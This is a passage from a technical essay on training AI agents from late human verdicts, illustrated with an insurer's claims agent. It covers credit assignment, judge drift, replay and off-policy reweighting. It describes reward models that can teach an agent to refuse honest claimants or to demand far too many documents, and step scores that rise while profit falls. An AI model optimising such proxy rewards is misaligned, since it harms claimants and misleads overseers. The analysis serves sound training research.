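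Of Fu-LLM's answers, 93.7% agreed with those of experts who had judged the same calls. At one hospital its rate was 92.3%, compared with 83.4% for four trainee radiologists. Some of its mistakes were about timing, a particular danger with late verdicts. For example, it could count an operation from before the trial as a new one.

To test for change over time, Shi and colleagues gave the same task to GPT-4, a model that OpenAI runs on its own servers, on three dates:

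| GPT-4 tested in | Agreement with experts | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 87.5% | 9.2% |
| January 2024 | 83.4% | 19.2% |
| April 2025 | 87.3% | 2.5% |

The false alarms are cases in which the experts answered "no" and the model did not. Overall agreement was almost the same on the first and last dates, but the kind of mistake had changed. An insurer that used such a judge could see its agent's error rate jump in January and fall the next year, even though the agent hadn't changed. Fu-LLM scored 94.7% on the same calls, but Shi and colleagues give only one figure for it, so they didn't measure its stability in the same way.

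The insurer can avoid this problem by storing a copy of the judging model and using it for all rulings it wants to compare. If it has to change models, it can run both on the same old files and see which rulings differ. It can't do this with a human panel, because last year's adjusters may have left or changed their opinions.

A stable judge still needs good evidence. The trial's official committee had also used medical records to establish who had undergone invasive angiography, an examination of the heart's arteries. Fu-LLM's answers about surgery matched the committee's rulings in only 53.2% of cases, and the experts who judged the phone calls matched them in 56.4%. The callers had asked about "surgery" because patients might not know the technical term. In almost a third of the calls the subject never came up, so even a better model could not have recovered that information from the transcripts.

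Models can also adapt to new definitions. In *Adaptive AI for Cardiovascular Event Adjudication*, Vemulapalli, Pena Guerra and colleagues (2026) developed a system on one trial and adjusted it to another using 20 suspected events for each type of outcome. It correctly classified 86.4% of the events that human reviewers had confirmed. When humans took over the 30% of cases in which the system was least certain, this rose to 95.6%. After a rule change like the one in August, the insurer could similarly have the panel judge a few examples and the cases in which the model is still uncertain.

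As with human committees, the disagreements had little effect on the trial's result. The hazard ratio was 1.02 with human rulings and 0.98 with the system alone. Marti-Castellote, Badrouchi and colleagues (2025) reported a similar result in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Adjudicate Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events in Clinical Trials*, which tested a system based on OpenAI's o1-mini. The system disagreed with the committee on 24% of possible heart attacks, yet the hazard ratio for the combined outcome was 0.91 with the system's rulings and 0.90 with the committee's. Matching a trial's overall result is therefore a weak test for a judge whose individual rulings will become training data.

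### From groups to single labels

The insurer can safely use the trial method to compare two rules if it assigns claims to them at random. Random mistakes by the panel shrink the measured difference between the rules but don't reverse it, as with the inaccurate simulator earlier.

The individual rulings are much less reliable. Suppose the panel misjudges 10% of correct decisions and 10% of wrong ones. Of 1,000 decisions under a rule with a true error rate of 10%, 100 are wrong, and the panel catches 90 of them. It also marks 90 of the 900 correct decisions as wrong. Half of its "wrong" rulings are therefore mistaken, and a developer who trains on them would penalise one good decision for every bad one. A majority vote of three independent reviewers with the same error rate would catch 97 of the bad decisions and mark 25 good ones as wrong, so about a fifth of the "wrong" rulings would still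 be mistaken.

Random mistakes also partly cancel out in training. A reward model trained on 700 rulings on burst pipes learns roughly how often the panel objects to such payments, and a few odd rulings make little difference. But with only five rulings on a rare kind of claim, two mistakes could teach it the opposite of what the panel believes.

A shared habit, such as the one that moved the cancer deaths in RECORD, is more dangerous because more data doesn't remove it. Suppose the insurer's panel rules a payment wrong whenever it can no longer verify the invoice, and that this affects 5% of payments under each rule, right or wrong. The measured error rates rise from 10% to 14.5% and from 15% to 19.25%. The gap shrinks only from 5 points to 4.75, so the same rule still has the lower error rate. But a reward model trained on these rulings learns that paying a customer with a hard-to-verify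 invoice is a mistake, and the agent will start refusing honest people whose garage has closed since the repair.

To prevent this, the insurer has to record the reason for each ruling. A developer can then leave out the payments that the panel rejected only for lack of records. Sending a sample of files to a second panel with different habits, as the FDA in effect did with RECORD, would help find habits that nobody thought to write down.

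The trial procedure also fits only part of the panel's work. Doctors have written definitions of a heart attack that two strangers can apply to the same file with fair agreement. The panel faces similar questions of fact, such as whether an invoice was forged or whether an agent entered a system without permission. But deciding whether the agent should have paid on the evidence it had means judging its conduct, which trial committees don't do. In the split panel described in the previous section, the group that establishes what happened can follow the trial procedure almost unchanged. The group that scores decisions can use the independent reviewers and the repeated files, but it has to work without knowing the outcome, which a trial committee never does.

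## Finding which action a late verdict is about

A ruling that the agent handled a claim badly doesn't show which step was wrong. A serious injury claim can stay open for six months, and in that time the agent may take 40 steps, such as requesting a medical report, phoning a garage or approving a payment. When the panel rules "wrong", it answers one yes-or-no question. Even if only one step was wrong and every answer is correct, finding that step takes five or six such answers (log₂ 40 ≈ 5.3).

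Some verdicts cover many claims. Suppose an auditor counts the wrong decisions in a half-year and reports only the total. With 18,000 decisions and an error rate of 10%, chance alone moves the total by about 40 from one half-year to the next, while a single decision can change it by at most 1. To detect that effect from totals, the insurer would have to compare about 25,000 half-years in which the agent got the decision right with 25,000 in which it got it wrong. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, also finds that the problem gets harder as models move from answering single questions to doing long tasks with many steps.

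### Discounting and luck

Reinforcement learning usually handles delay by discounting. It multiplies each reward *R* by a factor *γ* below 1 for every step between the action and the reward, so the total credited to an action is

$$Z = \sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k R_k$$

With a discount factor of *γ* = 0.99 per day, a verdict that arrives after 180 days keeps 16% of its value. If the insurer discounts per decision instead, even *γ* = 0.999 leaves about 0.00000002 of the value after 18,000 decisions, so training would effectively ignore the verdict.

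A related family of methods, TD(*λ*), passes each reward back to earlier actions and gives less to those further back. If the share shrinks by a factor of 0.999 per decision, the agent's latest decision would get about 66 million times as much blame as the January decision that the panel reviewed. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, accept time as a reasonable proxy for cause and effect but point out that it is only a heuristic. It is a bad heuristic for the insurer, because yesterday's decision can't have caused a complaint about January's.

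Setting the factor to 1 keeps the verdict at full strength, but an early action then also gets credit for everything that happened afterwards. *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Ramesh, He and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with someone who takes an umbrella in the morning and, after many unrelated events, stays dry in an afternoon shower. In the paper's simulation, only the first action matters. The right choice adds 0.02 to the final reward and the wrong one subtracts 0.02. At each of about 50 steps before the final reward, the agent receives either −0.08 or +0.12 at random.

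These random rewards make the total vary by about 0.7, while the choice changes it by only 0.04. An agent that compared totals would need around 5,000 runs with each action to tell which was better. An insurer that judged a January payment by its half-year profit would have the same problem, because storms and the price of car parts affect profit far more than one payment does.

### Moving the reward to the step that predicts it

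Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, prove that methods which pass credit back step by step can need a number of updates that grows exponentially with the delay. Their alternative is to train a model on completed cases to predict the final result from the record so far. Each step then gets the change in the prediction as its reward:

$$R_{t+1} = q(s_t, a_t) - q(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

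Here *q* is the expected final reward, given the situation *s* and the action *a*. Suppose a "wrong" ruling counts as −1 and a "right" one as 0. For one claim, the rewards might look like this:

| Event | Predicted chance of "wrong" | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Claim opened | 10% | −0.10 |
| Agent asks for the invoice | 8% | +0.02 |
| Agent accepts a photocopy without phoning the garage | 35% | −0.27 |
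| Agent pays | 36% | −0.01 |
| Panel rules "wrong" | 100% | −0.64 |

The rewards add up to −1, the same as the original verdict, but the photocopy now gets most of the blame assigned to the agent's own steps. Nothing in the earlier record predicted the last 0.64.

If the learner still adds up all later rewards, the best policy stays the same even when the predictions are poor, because the total for each case doesn't change. The method saves the most time when a developer trains each step only on its own reward, but this requires accurate predictions. On artificial tasks with delayed rewards, RUDDER learned exponentially faster than TD(*λ*). *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes several later variants, one of which divides the final reward equally among all steps.

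A step can predict trouble without causing it. Suppose the agent orders a second medical report mainly when a claimant sounds evasive on the phone, and the log leaves out phone calls. The predicted risk then jumps when the agent orders the report, so training penalises a sensible precaution.

### Working backwards from the outcome

Harutyunyan and colleagues ask how much more likely an action looks once the outcome is known. Let *π* be the probability that the agent chooses action *a* in situation *x*, and *h* the probability that it chose *a*, given what happened later. By Bayes' rule,

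$$\frac{h(a \mid x, \text{outcome})}{\pi(a \mid x)} = \frac{P(\text{outcome} \mid x, a)}{P(\text{outcome} \mid x)}$$

In the earlier example of outcomes as evidence, the agent skipped the invoice check for 20% of all payments but 60% of fraudulent ones. The ratio is 3, so fraud is three times as common after a skipped check as on average (12% against 4%). For payments with a check, the ratio is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, so their fraud rate is 2%. The length of the delay doesn't affect this calculation.

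The expected reward of an action then becomes

$$Q(x,a) = r(x,a) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k \ge 1} \gamma^k\, \frac{h_k(a \mid x, X_k)}{\pi(a \mid x)}\, R_k\Big]$$

where *r* is the immediate reward and $X_k$ is the situation *k* steps later. A later reward counts in full if the ratio is 1. Since it then counts equally for every action, it drops out when the learner compares them. One fraudulent payment also improves the estimates for both options, including the one the agent didn't choose.

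The method works only if the agent's behaviour varies. If the agent always skips the check, *h* and *π* are both 1, and skipping gets no blame however much fraud follows. The situation *x* also has to include whatever influenced the choice. If the agent skips the check mostly on small claims, and small claims have more fraud anyway, leaving claim size out of *x* will make the skipped check look responsible for the extra fraud.

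Another problem arises if the later situation reveals the action. A claim file normally contains the result of the invoice check, so the final file shows whether the agent made one. Then *h* is 1 for the action taken, and the method is as noisy as crediting the raw total. A 2023 method called COCOA avoids this by using the later reward instead of the later situation.

Ramesh and colleagues found a weakness in COCOA. It filters later rewards but gives an action full credit for the reward that comes immediately, including any random part. Their version, R-HCA, filters that reward too:

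$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k\, \frac{h_k(a \mid s, R_{t+k})}{\pi(a \mid s)}\, R_{t+k}\Big]$$

R-HCA differs from COCOA only in starting the filtered sum at *k* = 0. In a simple choice between two options, with *h* known exactly, this change reduced the variance of the training signal from 5.99 to 0.11. Ramesh and colleagues prove that R-HCA's variance is never higher than COCOA's in one-step problems or when the only reward comes at the end. In other problems, COCOA's variance can be lower.

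In the umbrella simulation, R-HCA learned faster than every alternative, even when it had to estimate *h*. In another test, the agent had to catch a falling fruit with a paddle that froze after the first four of 39 steps. With strong random rewards along the way, R-HCA did well and a standard method failed almost completely. When those rewards were weaker, the standard method was usually best. The hindsight methods also lagged far behind in Lunar Lander, a game with prompt feedback that depends on several things.

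The insurer's verdicts resemble the hard version of the fruit game, with an early action followed by months of noise. But *h* depends on the policy, so developers have to re-estimate it whenever the policy changes, usually from the latest data. The panel's latest rulings always concern a model three versions old, so the insurer would have to correct for that before training the current model.

### Asking a language model which step mattered

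These methods learn from many cases which steps matter. A language model already knows a good deal about insurance and medicine, so it may recognise a faulty step after reading a single record. *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) builds a training method on this idea:

1. The agent, itself a language model, attempts a task and gets a reward.
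2. For each situation along the way, a second model reads what happened from then on and writes advice for that situation.
3. The agent's model faces the same situation again, with the advice in its prompt.
4. The developer compares the probability of each action with and without the advice.

The comparison gives an estimate of the advantage *A*, which is how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour in that situation:

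$$A(s,a) \approx \beta\Big(\log \frac{\pi'(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)} + \log Z(s)\Big)$$

The probabilities with and without advice are *π′* and *π*₀, *β* is a scaling factor, and *Z* is a correction that is the same for every action in the situation. If advice raises the probability of requesting a medical report from 20% to 60%, the logarithm of *π′*/*π*₀ for that action is 1.1. If the only alternative is to pay at once, its probability falls from 80% to 40%, and its logarithm is −0.7. Training then makes the agent more likely to request the report without advice. To reduce noise, the method averages the estimates from several attempts.

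Researchers first tested the method on a row of cells with a key at one end and a door at the other, where they could calculate the true advantages. The method needed about 10 attempts to reach the accuracy that simple averaging reached with about 1,000. In four small grid-world games, a 3-billion-parameter model learned with about a tenth of the experience that a standard training method needed for a model of similar size. In one game, training still worked when the advice was right only 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

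These games are much easier than a claim, since any language model can predict that a locked door needs a key. The theory behind the method proves only that, for any two policies, the formula holds under some reward function, which may not be the panel's. If the second model attributes the verdict to the wrong step, the formula converts that error into scores that look exact. That model is also given the outcome of the case, so hindsight bias can affect its advice. The published version can only choose from a short list of actions.

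*Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) describes a similar method, HCAPO, in which a language model revises the estimated value of each step afterward. In *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that learn from a copy of themselves that has seen the consequences of an action. Learning from the copy alone brought only modest gains. When the agent also learned to predict the consequences, its success rate in simulated customer service was 6.4 percentage points higher than with an existing method of this kind. The consequences in that study appeared immediately, so the result may not apply to verdicts that take months.

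### When the total is not enough

Sometimes no method can recover the missing information in a reasonable number of attempts. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) constructs a set of two-step tasks in which the rewards depend on *d* unknown numbers. A learner that sees the reward for each step needs roughly *d*²/*ε*² attempts to get within *ε* of the best policy, while one that sees only the sum of the rewards needs a number of attempts that grows exponentially with *d*.

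Suppose a lock has 20 switches. If a light shows whether each switch is right, 20 flips are enough to open the lock, but if the only feedback is whether it opens, there are about a million combinations to try. Adding two scores together can hide information in a similar way. If the second score falls by as much as the first rises, the total stays flat until the learner happens to come close to the right answer.

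Chen and colleagues also show that outcomes are enough when, roughly, one manageable collection of cases covers all the situations that any candidate policy could lead to. The number of attempts guaranteed to be enough is then at most about *H* times the number with step-by-step rewards, where *H* is the number of steps. They call this "almost" equivalent, but for a claim with 40 steps the factor could turn 700 rulings into 28,000, or 280 days of claims.

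Chen and colleagues show that a learner that fits the reward model first, as RLHF usually does, can get stuck because its policy never visits the cases that would expose the reward model's mistakes. Their algorithm instead estimates the rewards and the value of each action together.

### SMB Bench

Bansal and colleagues' SMB Bench, the simulated wholesale business described at the start, shows how well current models connect causes and delayed effects on their own. Every morning, the model starts a new conversation and can learn about earlier days only from the business database and its own notebook. It checks sales, compares suppliers and places orders. It can also protect a customer from shortfalls by having the business buy any missing goods at a local market for about 2.5 times the wholesale price.

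Besides losing later orders, a business that runs short can't see how much it failed to sell, because shoppers who find an empty shelf leave no trace in the sales records. Each of six businesses comes in three versions. In the normal version, customers don't react to shortfalls. In the second they do, and in the third the cheapest supplier also becomes unreliable from day 21. All three look identical on day 0. Sixteen models completed 859 simulated quarters, with these average profits:

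| Buyer | Profit per quarter |
|---|---|
| Program that knows the future | $16,923 |
| Program written from expert practice | $10,795 |
| GPT-6 Astra, the best model | $7,749 |
| Fixed buying rule | $6,412 |
| GPT-6 Luna, the worst model | −$8,667 |

Only three models beat the fixed rule, which keeps no notes and never adapts. In the audit of 323 quarters described at the start, models wrote down the link between shortfalls and falling orders in 21.4% of them and promptly acted on it in 3.7%. Grok 4.7 noted the link in 26 quarters and never acted on it within three days. In two matched runs of the same business, it concluded both times that shortfalls did no harm. This was true in one run, but in the other its unprotected customers cut their orders to 11–20% of the original volume.

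The two percentages make some models look worse than they were. By day 14, Gemini 4 Argon had protected all customers in the quarters where only customers reacted, and GPT-6 Astra had protected nearly all of them, so they had little or no room to extend their protection. Bansal and colleagues therefore also measured how much each of the nine audited models extended its protection after day 14. None reliably extended it more when customers reacted than in normal quarters.

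The models often failed to act on their notes about stock too. In 107 of 136 cases, they stocked less than 60% of the demand they had forecast in writing. To find out whether this mattered, Bansal and colleagues replayed quarters in which GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol had noted a need to restock, and this time placed the orders. This improved the quarter's result by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales.

### Training on replayed states

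The simulator can restore any morning exactly, which Bansal and colleagues used to train a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B. They picked a morning between days 60 and 85 from an earlier run by a leading model and let Qwen finish the quarter four times. All four attempts had the same history and the same future random events, so differences in profit came from Qwen's own decisions. An attempt scored *R* = 1 if it earned more than the original run and 0 otherwise. Its weight in training was

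$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\bar{R}}$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the average of the four scores. If one attempt in four succeeded, it got a weight of +3 and the others −1. Training used 64 attempts from 16 mornings. Half of these mornings contributed nothing, because all four attempts had succeeded or all had failed.

Bansal and colleagues then tested the model on a business it had never seen, for 12 quarters before and 12 after training, with the same instructions:

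| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Times it withdrew protection, per quarter | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| Quarters with a loss above $10,000 | 3 | 1 |
| Recognised the effect of empty shelves | 84.7% | 85.6% |
| Average profit | −$5,984 | −$4,495 |

Training made the model stick to its decisions but hardly changed what it noticed. The profit difference of $1,489 has a standard error of $1,133, so it could be due to chance. The trained model also spent a lot to keep its promises to customers. It spent $11,868 a quarter at the local market, compared with $4,190 for GPT-6 Astra, and nearly 90% of that $11,868 was spent when it had affordable wholesale offers. It mainly needed to order earlier and keep more stock. Its practice runs all began on day 60 or later, so it couldn't see any consequence in them that took more than 30 days to appear.

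A related model trained on the logged actions of 44 successful runs broke down in 17 of 24 attempts, possibly because the logs didn't include the reasoning behind those actions. Scoring profit in dollars also caused problems, because a crashed attempt counted as a $65,000 loss and made the other three attempts from the same morning look excellent even when they had done poorly.

The third failure shows a risk of crediting each step separately. Bansal and colleagues rewarded individual restocking decisions, and the scores for these decisions rose while quarterly profit fell. Products share delivery trucks and cash, so an order that looks good alone can make the others worse. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes mixing a score for the whole task with a score for each step, in proportions set by the model's uncertainty about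 its action.

### What to save on the day of the action

A simulator saves everything an evaluator could need, but the insurer has to choose in January what to save for the panel's review in July. The saved copy of the file, recommended earlier to guard against hindsight, should include every document the agent opened and every search result it received. Otherwise, an evaluator can't tell whether the agent misread a warning or never saw it.

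The record should also list the options the agent had and the probability it gave to each. If an inspector wasn't available that day, nobody should blame the agent for not sending one. The probabilities are the *π* in the hindsight formula, and the insurer also needs them to correct for later changes in the agent's policy. If the company that supplies the model doesn't reveal them, the insurer can take a sample of files and run the agent on each one 20 times on the same day. If the agent skips the invoice check in 4 of 20 runs, its probability of skipping the check is roughly 20%.

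Finally, the insurer needs the exact model version, its instructions, tools and settings, and a way to run it again. A name such as "version 1" is of little use once the supplier has withdrawn the model.

A stored explanation may not contain the real reason for a decision, because many suppliers provide only a summary of a model's reasoning. Bansal and colleagues examined 91 decisions to hold back stock for which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol had written the reason in their notebooks. The suppliers' summaries explained none of the 91, while DeepSeek's full reasoning explained 43 of 45 similar decisions. The insurer should therefore have the agent write a short reason into the file when it acts.

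### Replaying a decision

Even a complete log often leaves the cause of a failure unclear. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) tested whether language models could find the decisive error in logs of failed tasks from 127 systems in which several AI agents worked together. One method showed a model the log step by step until the model reported an error, and another repeatedly halved the part of the log being searched. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the decisive step in only 14.2%.

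Better readers might improve on these figures, but *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that reading alone can't separate a cause from something that happened alongside the failure. It cites a study of failed agents which found that poor checking of results was also frequent in successful runs. A reader can therefore easily blame poor checking for a failure that might have happened anyway.

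A replay tests this directly. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) goes back to one step, lets the same model choose again, and measures how the results change. For the insurer, the effect of a phone call to the garage on the agent's decision would be

$$\text{effect} = P(\text{pays} \mid \text{no call}) - P(\text{pays} \mid \text{call})$$

Suppose the insurer restores the January file and runs version 1 from that point 100 times without the call and 100 times with it. If the agent pays 90 times without the call and 20 times with it, the call lowers the chance of payment by 70 percentage points, give or take 10. If it pays 90 times either way, leaving out the call made no difference, even if the omission looks careless in the log.

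*Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) points out that rerunning a whole task is expensive and that the runs may diverge for reasons unrelated to the change. Repeating the runs many times helps, and so does keeping the random events the same, as Bansal and colleagues did. Changing a step can also fix the result even if that step wasn't the original cause. *ReplayRCA* (2026), which scores a diagnosis by whether acting on it changes the result, makes this distinction. For example, passing the claim to a human just before paying might have prevented the loss, even though the agent made the mistake 20 steps earlier.

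The insurer can restore the agent and the file, but not the claimant or the garage. Somebody has to supply the garage's answer for the replay with the call, and a dishonest garage might have confirmed a forged invoice. A replay also can't show whether prompt treatment would have prevented a disability. The panel can give an opinion, but even doctors often disagree about such causes.

For new claims, the insurer can find out by having the agent phone the garage in a random half of cases and comparing how many payments in each group turn out to be fraudulent. If the call itself lowers the fraud rate from 12% to 2%, about 100 payments in each group would be enough to show it. The agent could make those payments in a few days, but the insurer would have to wait 180 days for the rulings.

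## Training a changed model on old verdicts

Suppose version 1 paid a claim on day 20, and on day 200 the panel rules that it should have phoned the garage first. The insurer is about to train version 5, starting from version 4, which may already phone garages or handle such claims in a way that version 1 never did. The developer can use the ruling in two ways. In a direct update, the developer adjusts the model to make version 1's recorded action less likely. Alternatively, the developer adds the ruling to the reward model's training data, and the reward model then scores whatever the current model does in training.

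Both routes have trouble when the policy changes, even if the claims and the panel's standards stay the same. This section treats the claims and standards as fixed, except where it discusses how to distinguish the causes of drift.

### Reweighting old actions

The record contains actions in the proportions in which version 1 chose them. If version 1 skipped the invoice check on 20% of payments and version 4 skips it on 5%, skipped checks are overrepresented. Importance weighting corrects this by multiplying each old result by the ratio of the action's probability under the current policy to its probability under the old one:

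$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_{\text{new}}}[R(a)] = \sum_a \pi_{\text{old}}(a)\,\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a)}\,R(a) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}[w(a)\,R(a)]$$

The old probabilities cancel, so the weighted average of old results equals the average that the current policy would get. Skipped checks get a weight of 0.05/0.20 = 0.25, and completed checks get 0.95/0.80 = 1.19. At the earlier fraud rates of 12% after a skipped check and 2% after a completed one, 4% of version 1's payments were fraudulent. The weighted record gives 2.5%, the correct rate for version 4.

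The price is precision, because a few heavily weighted cases count for more than the rest. A common rule of thumb is that *n* weighted samples are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[w^2]}$$

fresh ones. The mean squared weight is 1.14 in this example, so version 1's 6,000 rulings are worth about 5,260 fresh rulings. That is a small loss. But if version 1 had never skipped a check, there would be no such cases to reweight.

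Importance weighting becomes unreliable when the action is a long text. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the weight of the whole text is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If the current model is 1% more likely than the old one to choose each of 1,000 tokens, the weight is 1.01 to the power of 1,000, or about 21,000.

The usual measure of how far two models have moved apart is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence *D*. It is the average of log *w* over texts that the new model writes, in units called nats. It sets a minimum for the mean squared weight:

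$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[w^2] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[w] \ge e^{\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[\log w]} = e^{D}$$

The first step uses the definition of *w*, and the second holds because the average of an exponential is never smaller than the exponential of the average. Suppose the models differ by an average of 0.01 nats per token, which is about the difference between choosing one of two words 50% of the time and choosing it 57% of the time. Over 1,000 tokens, *D* is 10, so the mean squared weight is at least $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Matching one new ruling therefore takes at least about 22,000 old ones, so version 1's 6,000 rulings are together worth at most about a quarter of a new ruling.

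The real loss is often much greater than this minimum. If the logarithms of the weights follow a bell curve, the mean squared weight is $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. Under the same assumption, the 6,000 rulings would be worth 700 fresh ones only if the models differed by no more than about 0.001 nats per token.

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, measured this loss while training a small language model on a fixed pool of its earlier answers to maths problems. After 160 training updates, the effective sample size was already less than a thousandth of the number of answers. Developers therefore usually cap the weights or apply them to each token separately. This prevents a few samples from dominating the update, but it biases the weighted average.

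The insurer can avoid much of the problem by weighting decisions instead of texts. If the panel cares only about whether the agent checked the invoice, two differently worded records of a completed check count as the same action, and the mild weights of 0.25 and 1.19 apply. But a case with 40 such decisions would have a mean squared weight of $1.14^{40}$, or about 190, so the 6,000 rulings would be worth about 31 fresh ones. If the panel names the step that was wrong, the insurer needs a weight only for that step.

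### How much staleness current methods tolerate

Developers of language models routinely train on old data, because their systems write new answers while training continues on earlier ones. They measure an answer's staleness by the number of training updates the model has had since writing it.

Training can collapse even when a model learns from answers it produced only a few updates earlier. In *GAC*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on maths problems with GRPO, a standard method that compares several answers to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Training collapsed after about 220 updates when the answers were 8 updates old, after about 150 when they were 16 updates old, and after about 130 when they were 32 updates old.

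Successive updates normally push a model in almost unrelated directions. Xu and colleagues found that with stale data they start to push it the same way, so the model overshoots. A method called GAC compares each update with the previous one and shrinks the part they share, or skips the update if the two are too similar. With answers 16 updates old, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with GAC averaged 53.7% on seven maths tests, compared with 53.8% for training on fresh answers and 48.0% for GRPO on the same stale data. Training with GAC also remained stable when the answers were 32 updates old.

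Zhang and Zhang went up to 128 updates by doing without importance weights. Their method, GGPO, gives each answer an adjusted reward

$$r - \beta \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}$$

where *r* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a recent copy of the model, and *β* sets the penalty for moving away from that copy. For the best policy under this penalty, every answer to the same problem has the same adjusted reward. GGPO therefore trains the model to reduce the differences within each group of answers, whichever version wrote them. As the interval between fresh batches grew from 8 to 128 updates, average accuracy on five maths tests stayed between 46.3% and 46.6%. GRPO fell from 42.6% to 39.0%, and capped importance weights raised the latter figure only to 40.7%.

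GGPO still needs fresh answers eventually. When Zhang and Zhang trained only on the fixed pool, accuracy on one test rose from 33% to 60% over 240 updates and then declined. The method would also be hard to apply to old claims because it compares several answers to the same problem, and the agent decided each claim only once.

Large production systems generally keep staleness much lower. *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has trained a model of about 500 billion parameters. The system lets several versions of a model write answers at once but limits how far the oldest can lag behind. In a test on a 32-billion-parameter model, training with limits of one and three versions closely followed training on fresh data for 100 updates, although learning was somewhat slower with the limit of three.

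If a developer discards answers that arrive late, the remaining answers are not a random sample. In the data that Hu and colleagues examined, the longest 1% of answers were more than ten times as long as the median. They argue that these long answers are often the most valuable for training because they contain the most intricate reasoning. Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, warn that rejecting answers by age may disproportionately remove harder problems, since long answers span more model updates. Similarly, an insurer that trained only on early rulings would miss many complicated injury claims.

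Li and colleagues separate the time an answer takes to write from the time it then waits for training. They count the waiting time in full, but count the writing time less if the updated model would still assign similar probabilities to the text already written. When too many answers are waiting, they discard those with the highest total. Their method performed as well as training on fresh answers and used 47% less computing time. Nearly all of the insurer's delay is waiting time, but the insurer too could directly measure how much the model's behaviour has changed on each file.

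The number of days these limits cover depends on how many updates the insurer makes to its model in that time. If each version takes 1,000 updates to train, version 4 is 3,000 updates away from version 1, more than 23 times the longest interval in the GGPO experiment. The models in these experiments also trained on maths problems whose answers a program can check, so the results show what happens when only the policy changes.

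### Adding a late score to a later update

Raj's Retroactive Advantage Correction is meant for systems that have a quick provisional score for every action and a better score that comes later. It works in three steps:

1. The developer trains on the quick score immediately and puts the action in a queue, together with that score and the action's probability at the time.
2. When the late score arrives, the method calculates how far the quick score was off.
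3. In the next training update, it adds a correction to the action's estimated advantage over the agent's usual behaviour.

The correction for an action whose late score arrives Δ updates later is

$$\delta = \alpha\, e^{-\Delta/1000}\, \min\!\left(1, \frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{then}}(a)}\right)\,(r_{\text{late}} - r_{\text{quick}})$$

where *α* is an adjustable gain, normally 1. The exponential gives older cases slightly less weight, and the next factor is an importance weight capped at 1. Suppose an adjuster graded a payment "sound", which corresponds to a 5% chance of a "wrong" ruling and a quick score of −0.05. The panel then rules it wrong, for a late score of −1. If 20 updates have passed and the current model is half as likely to make the payment, the correction is 0.98 × 0.5 × (−0.95) = −0.47.

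Raj proves that the expected total correction equals (1 − *η*) times the expected total error of the quick scores, where *η* is the share of the correction that fades with age or never arrives. After 3,000 updates, the exponential decay leaves only 5% of a correction. When every delay has the same known length, a higher *α* can compensate exactly for this fading.

The proof also requires two conditions on the importance weights. One is that the capped weight averages 1. With a cap of 1, this holds only if the policy hasn't changed. Otherwise the average falls below 1 by the total variation distance between the two policies, which is the amount of probability that has moved from some actions to others. The average is 0.85 in the invoice example, so 15% of the correction is lost. For the 1,000-token texts, with weights that follow the bell curve, the average is about 0.025, so nearly all of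 the correction is lost.

The other condition is that, for a given action in a given situation, the weight is independent of the quick score's error. Training on the quick scores can violate this. If an adjuster grades a good decision too harshly, training makes the agent less likely to repeat it. When the panel later overturns the grade, the decision's weight is below 1, so the correction reverses only part of the undeserved penalty. If the grade is too generous, training makes the agent more likely to repeat the decision, but the cap holds the weight at 1, so the correction applies in full.

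In the three-state toy problem described at the start, the method reduced the policy's error 48-fold. Raj treats this as the upper end of a range. Across five randomly generated problems of the same size, the average reduction was 18-fold, and with 20 states and 8 actions it was under 5-fold. In the main test, the policy that chose the actions never changed, so every importance weight was 1.

Raj also checked the method on 500 answers from a language model with 8 billion parameters, using an untrained scorer for the quick scores. With a fixed delay of 5 steps, the method made the error between the quick scores and the late ones 1.4 times smaller. With two kinds of variable delay, it made almost no difference. Raj didn't train the model on the corrected scores, so the experiment couldn't show whether the model would have improved.

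The longest delays in any of these tests were 200 updates, and the late score was always a ground-truth value that didn't depend on when it arrived. Such tests can't establish anything about verdicts that take months. The insurer could still use the queue and the formula for its grades and rulings, but the theorem wouldn't guarantee the result.

### How a reward model goes out of date

A reward model doesn't need these weights, because it scores the current model's own decisions. But its errors grow as those decisions become less like the ones it was trained on.

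Suppose version 1 asked claimants for zero, one, two or three documents, and the panel gave those decisions 4, 5, 6 and 7 points out of 10, respectively. A simple reward model learns that each document adds a point, which is accurate for everything version 1 did. Training the agent on this reward model teaches it to ask for more documents. At eight documents the reward model predicts 12 points, but the panel would give 3, because honest claimants would wait weeks for their money.

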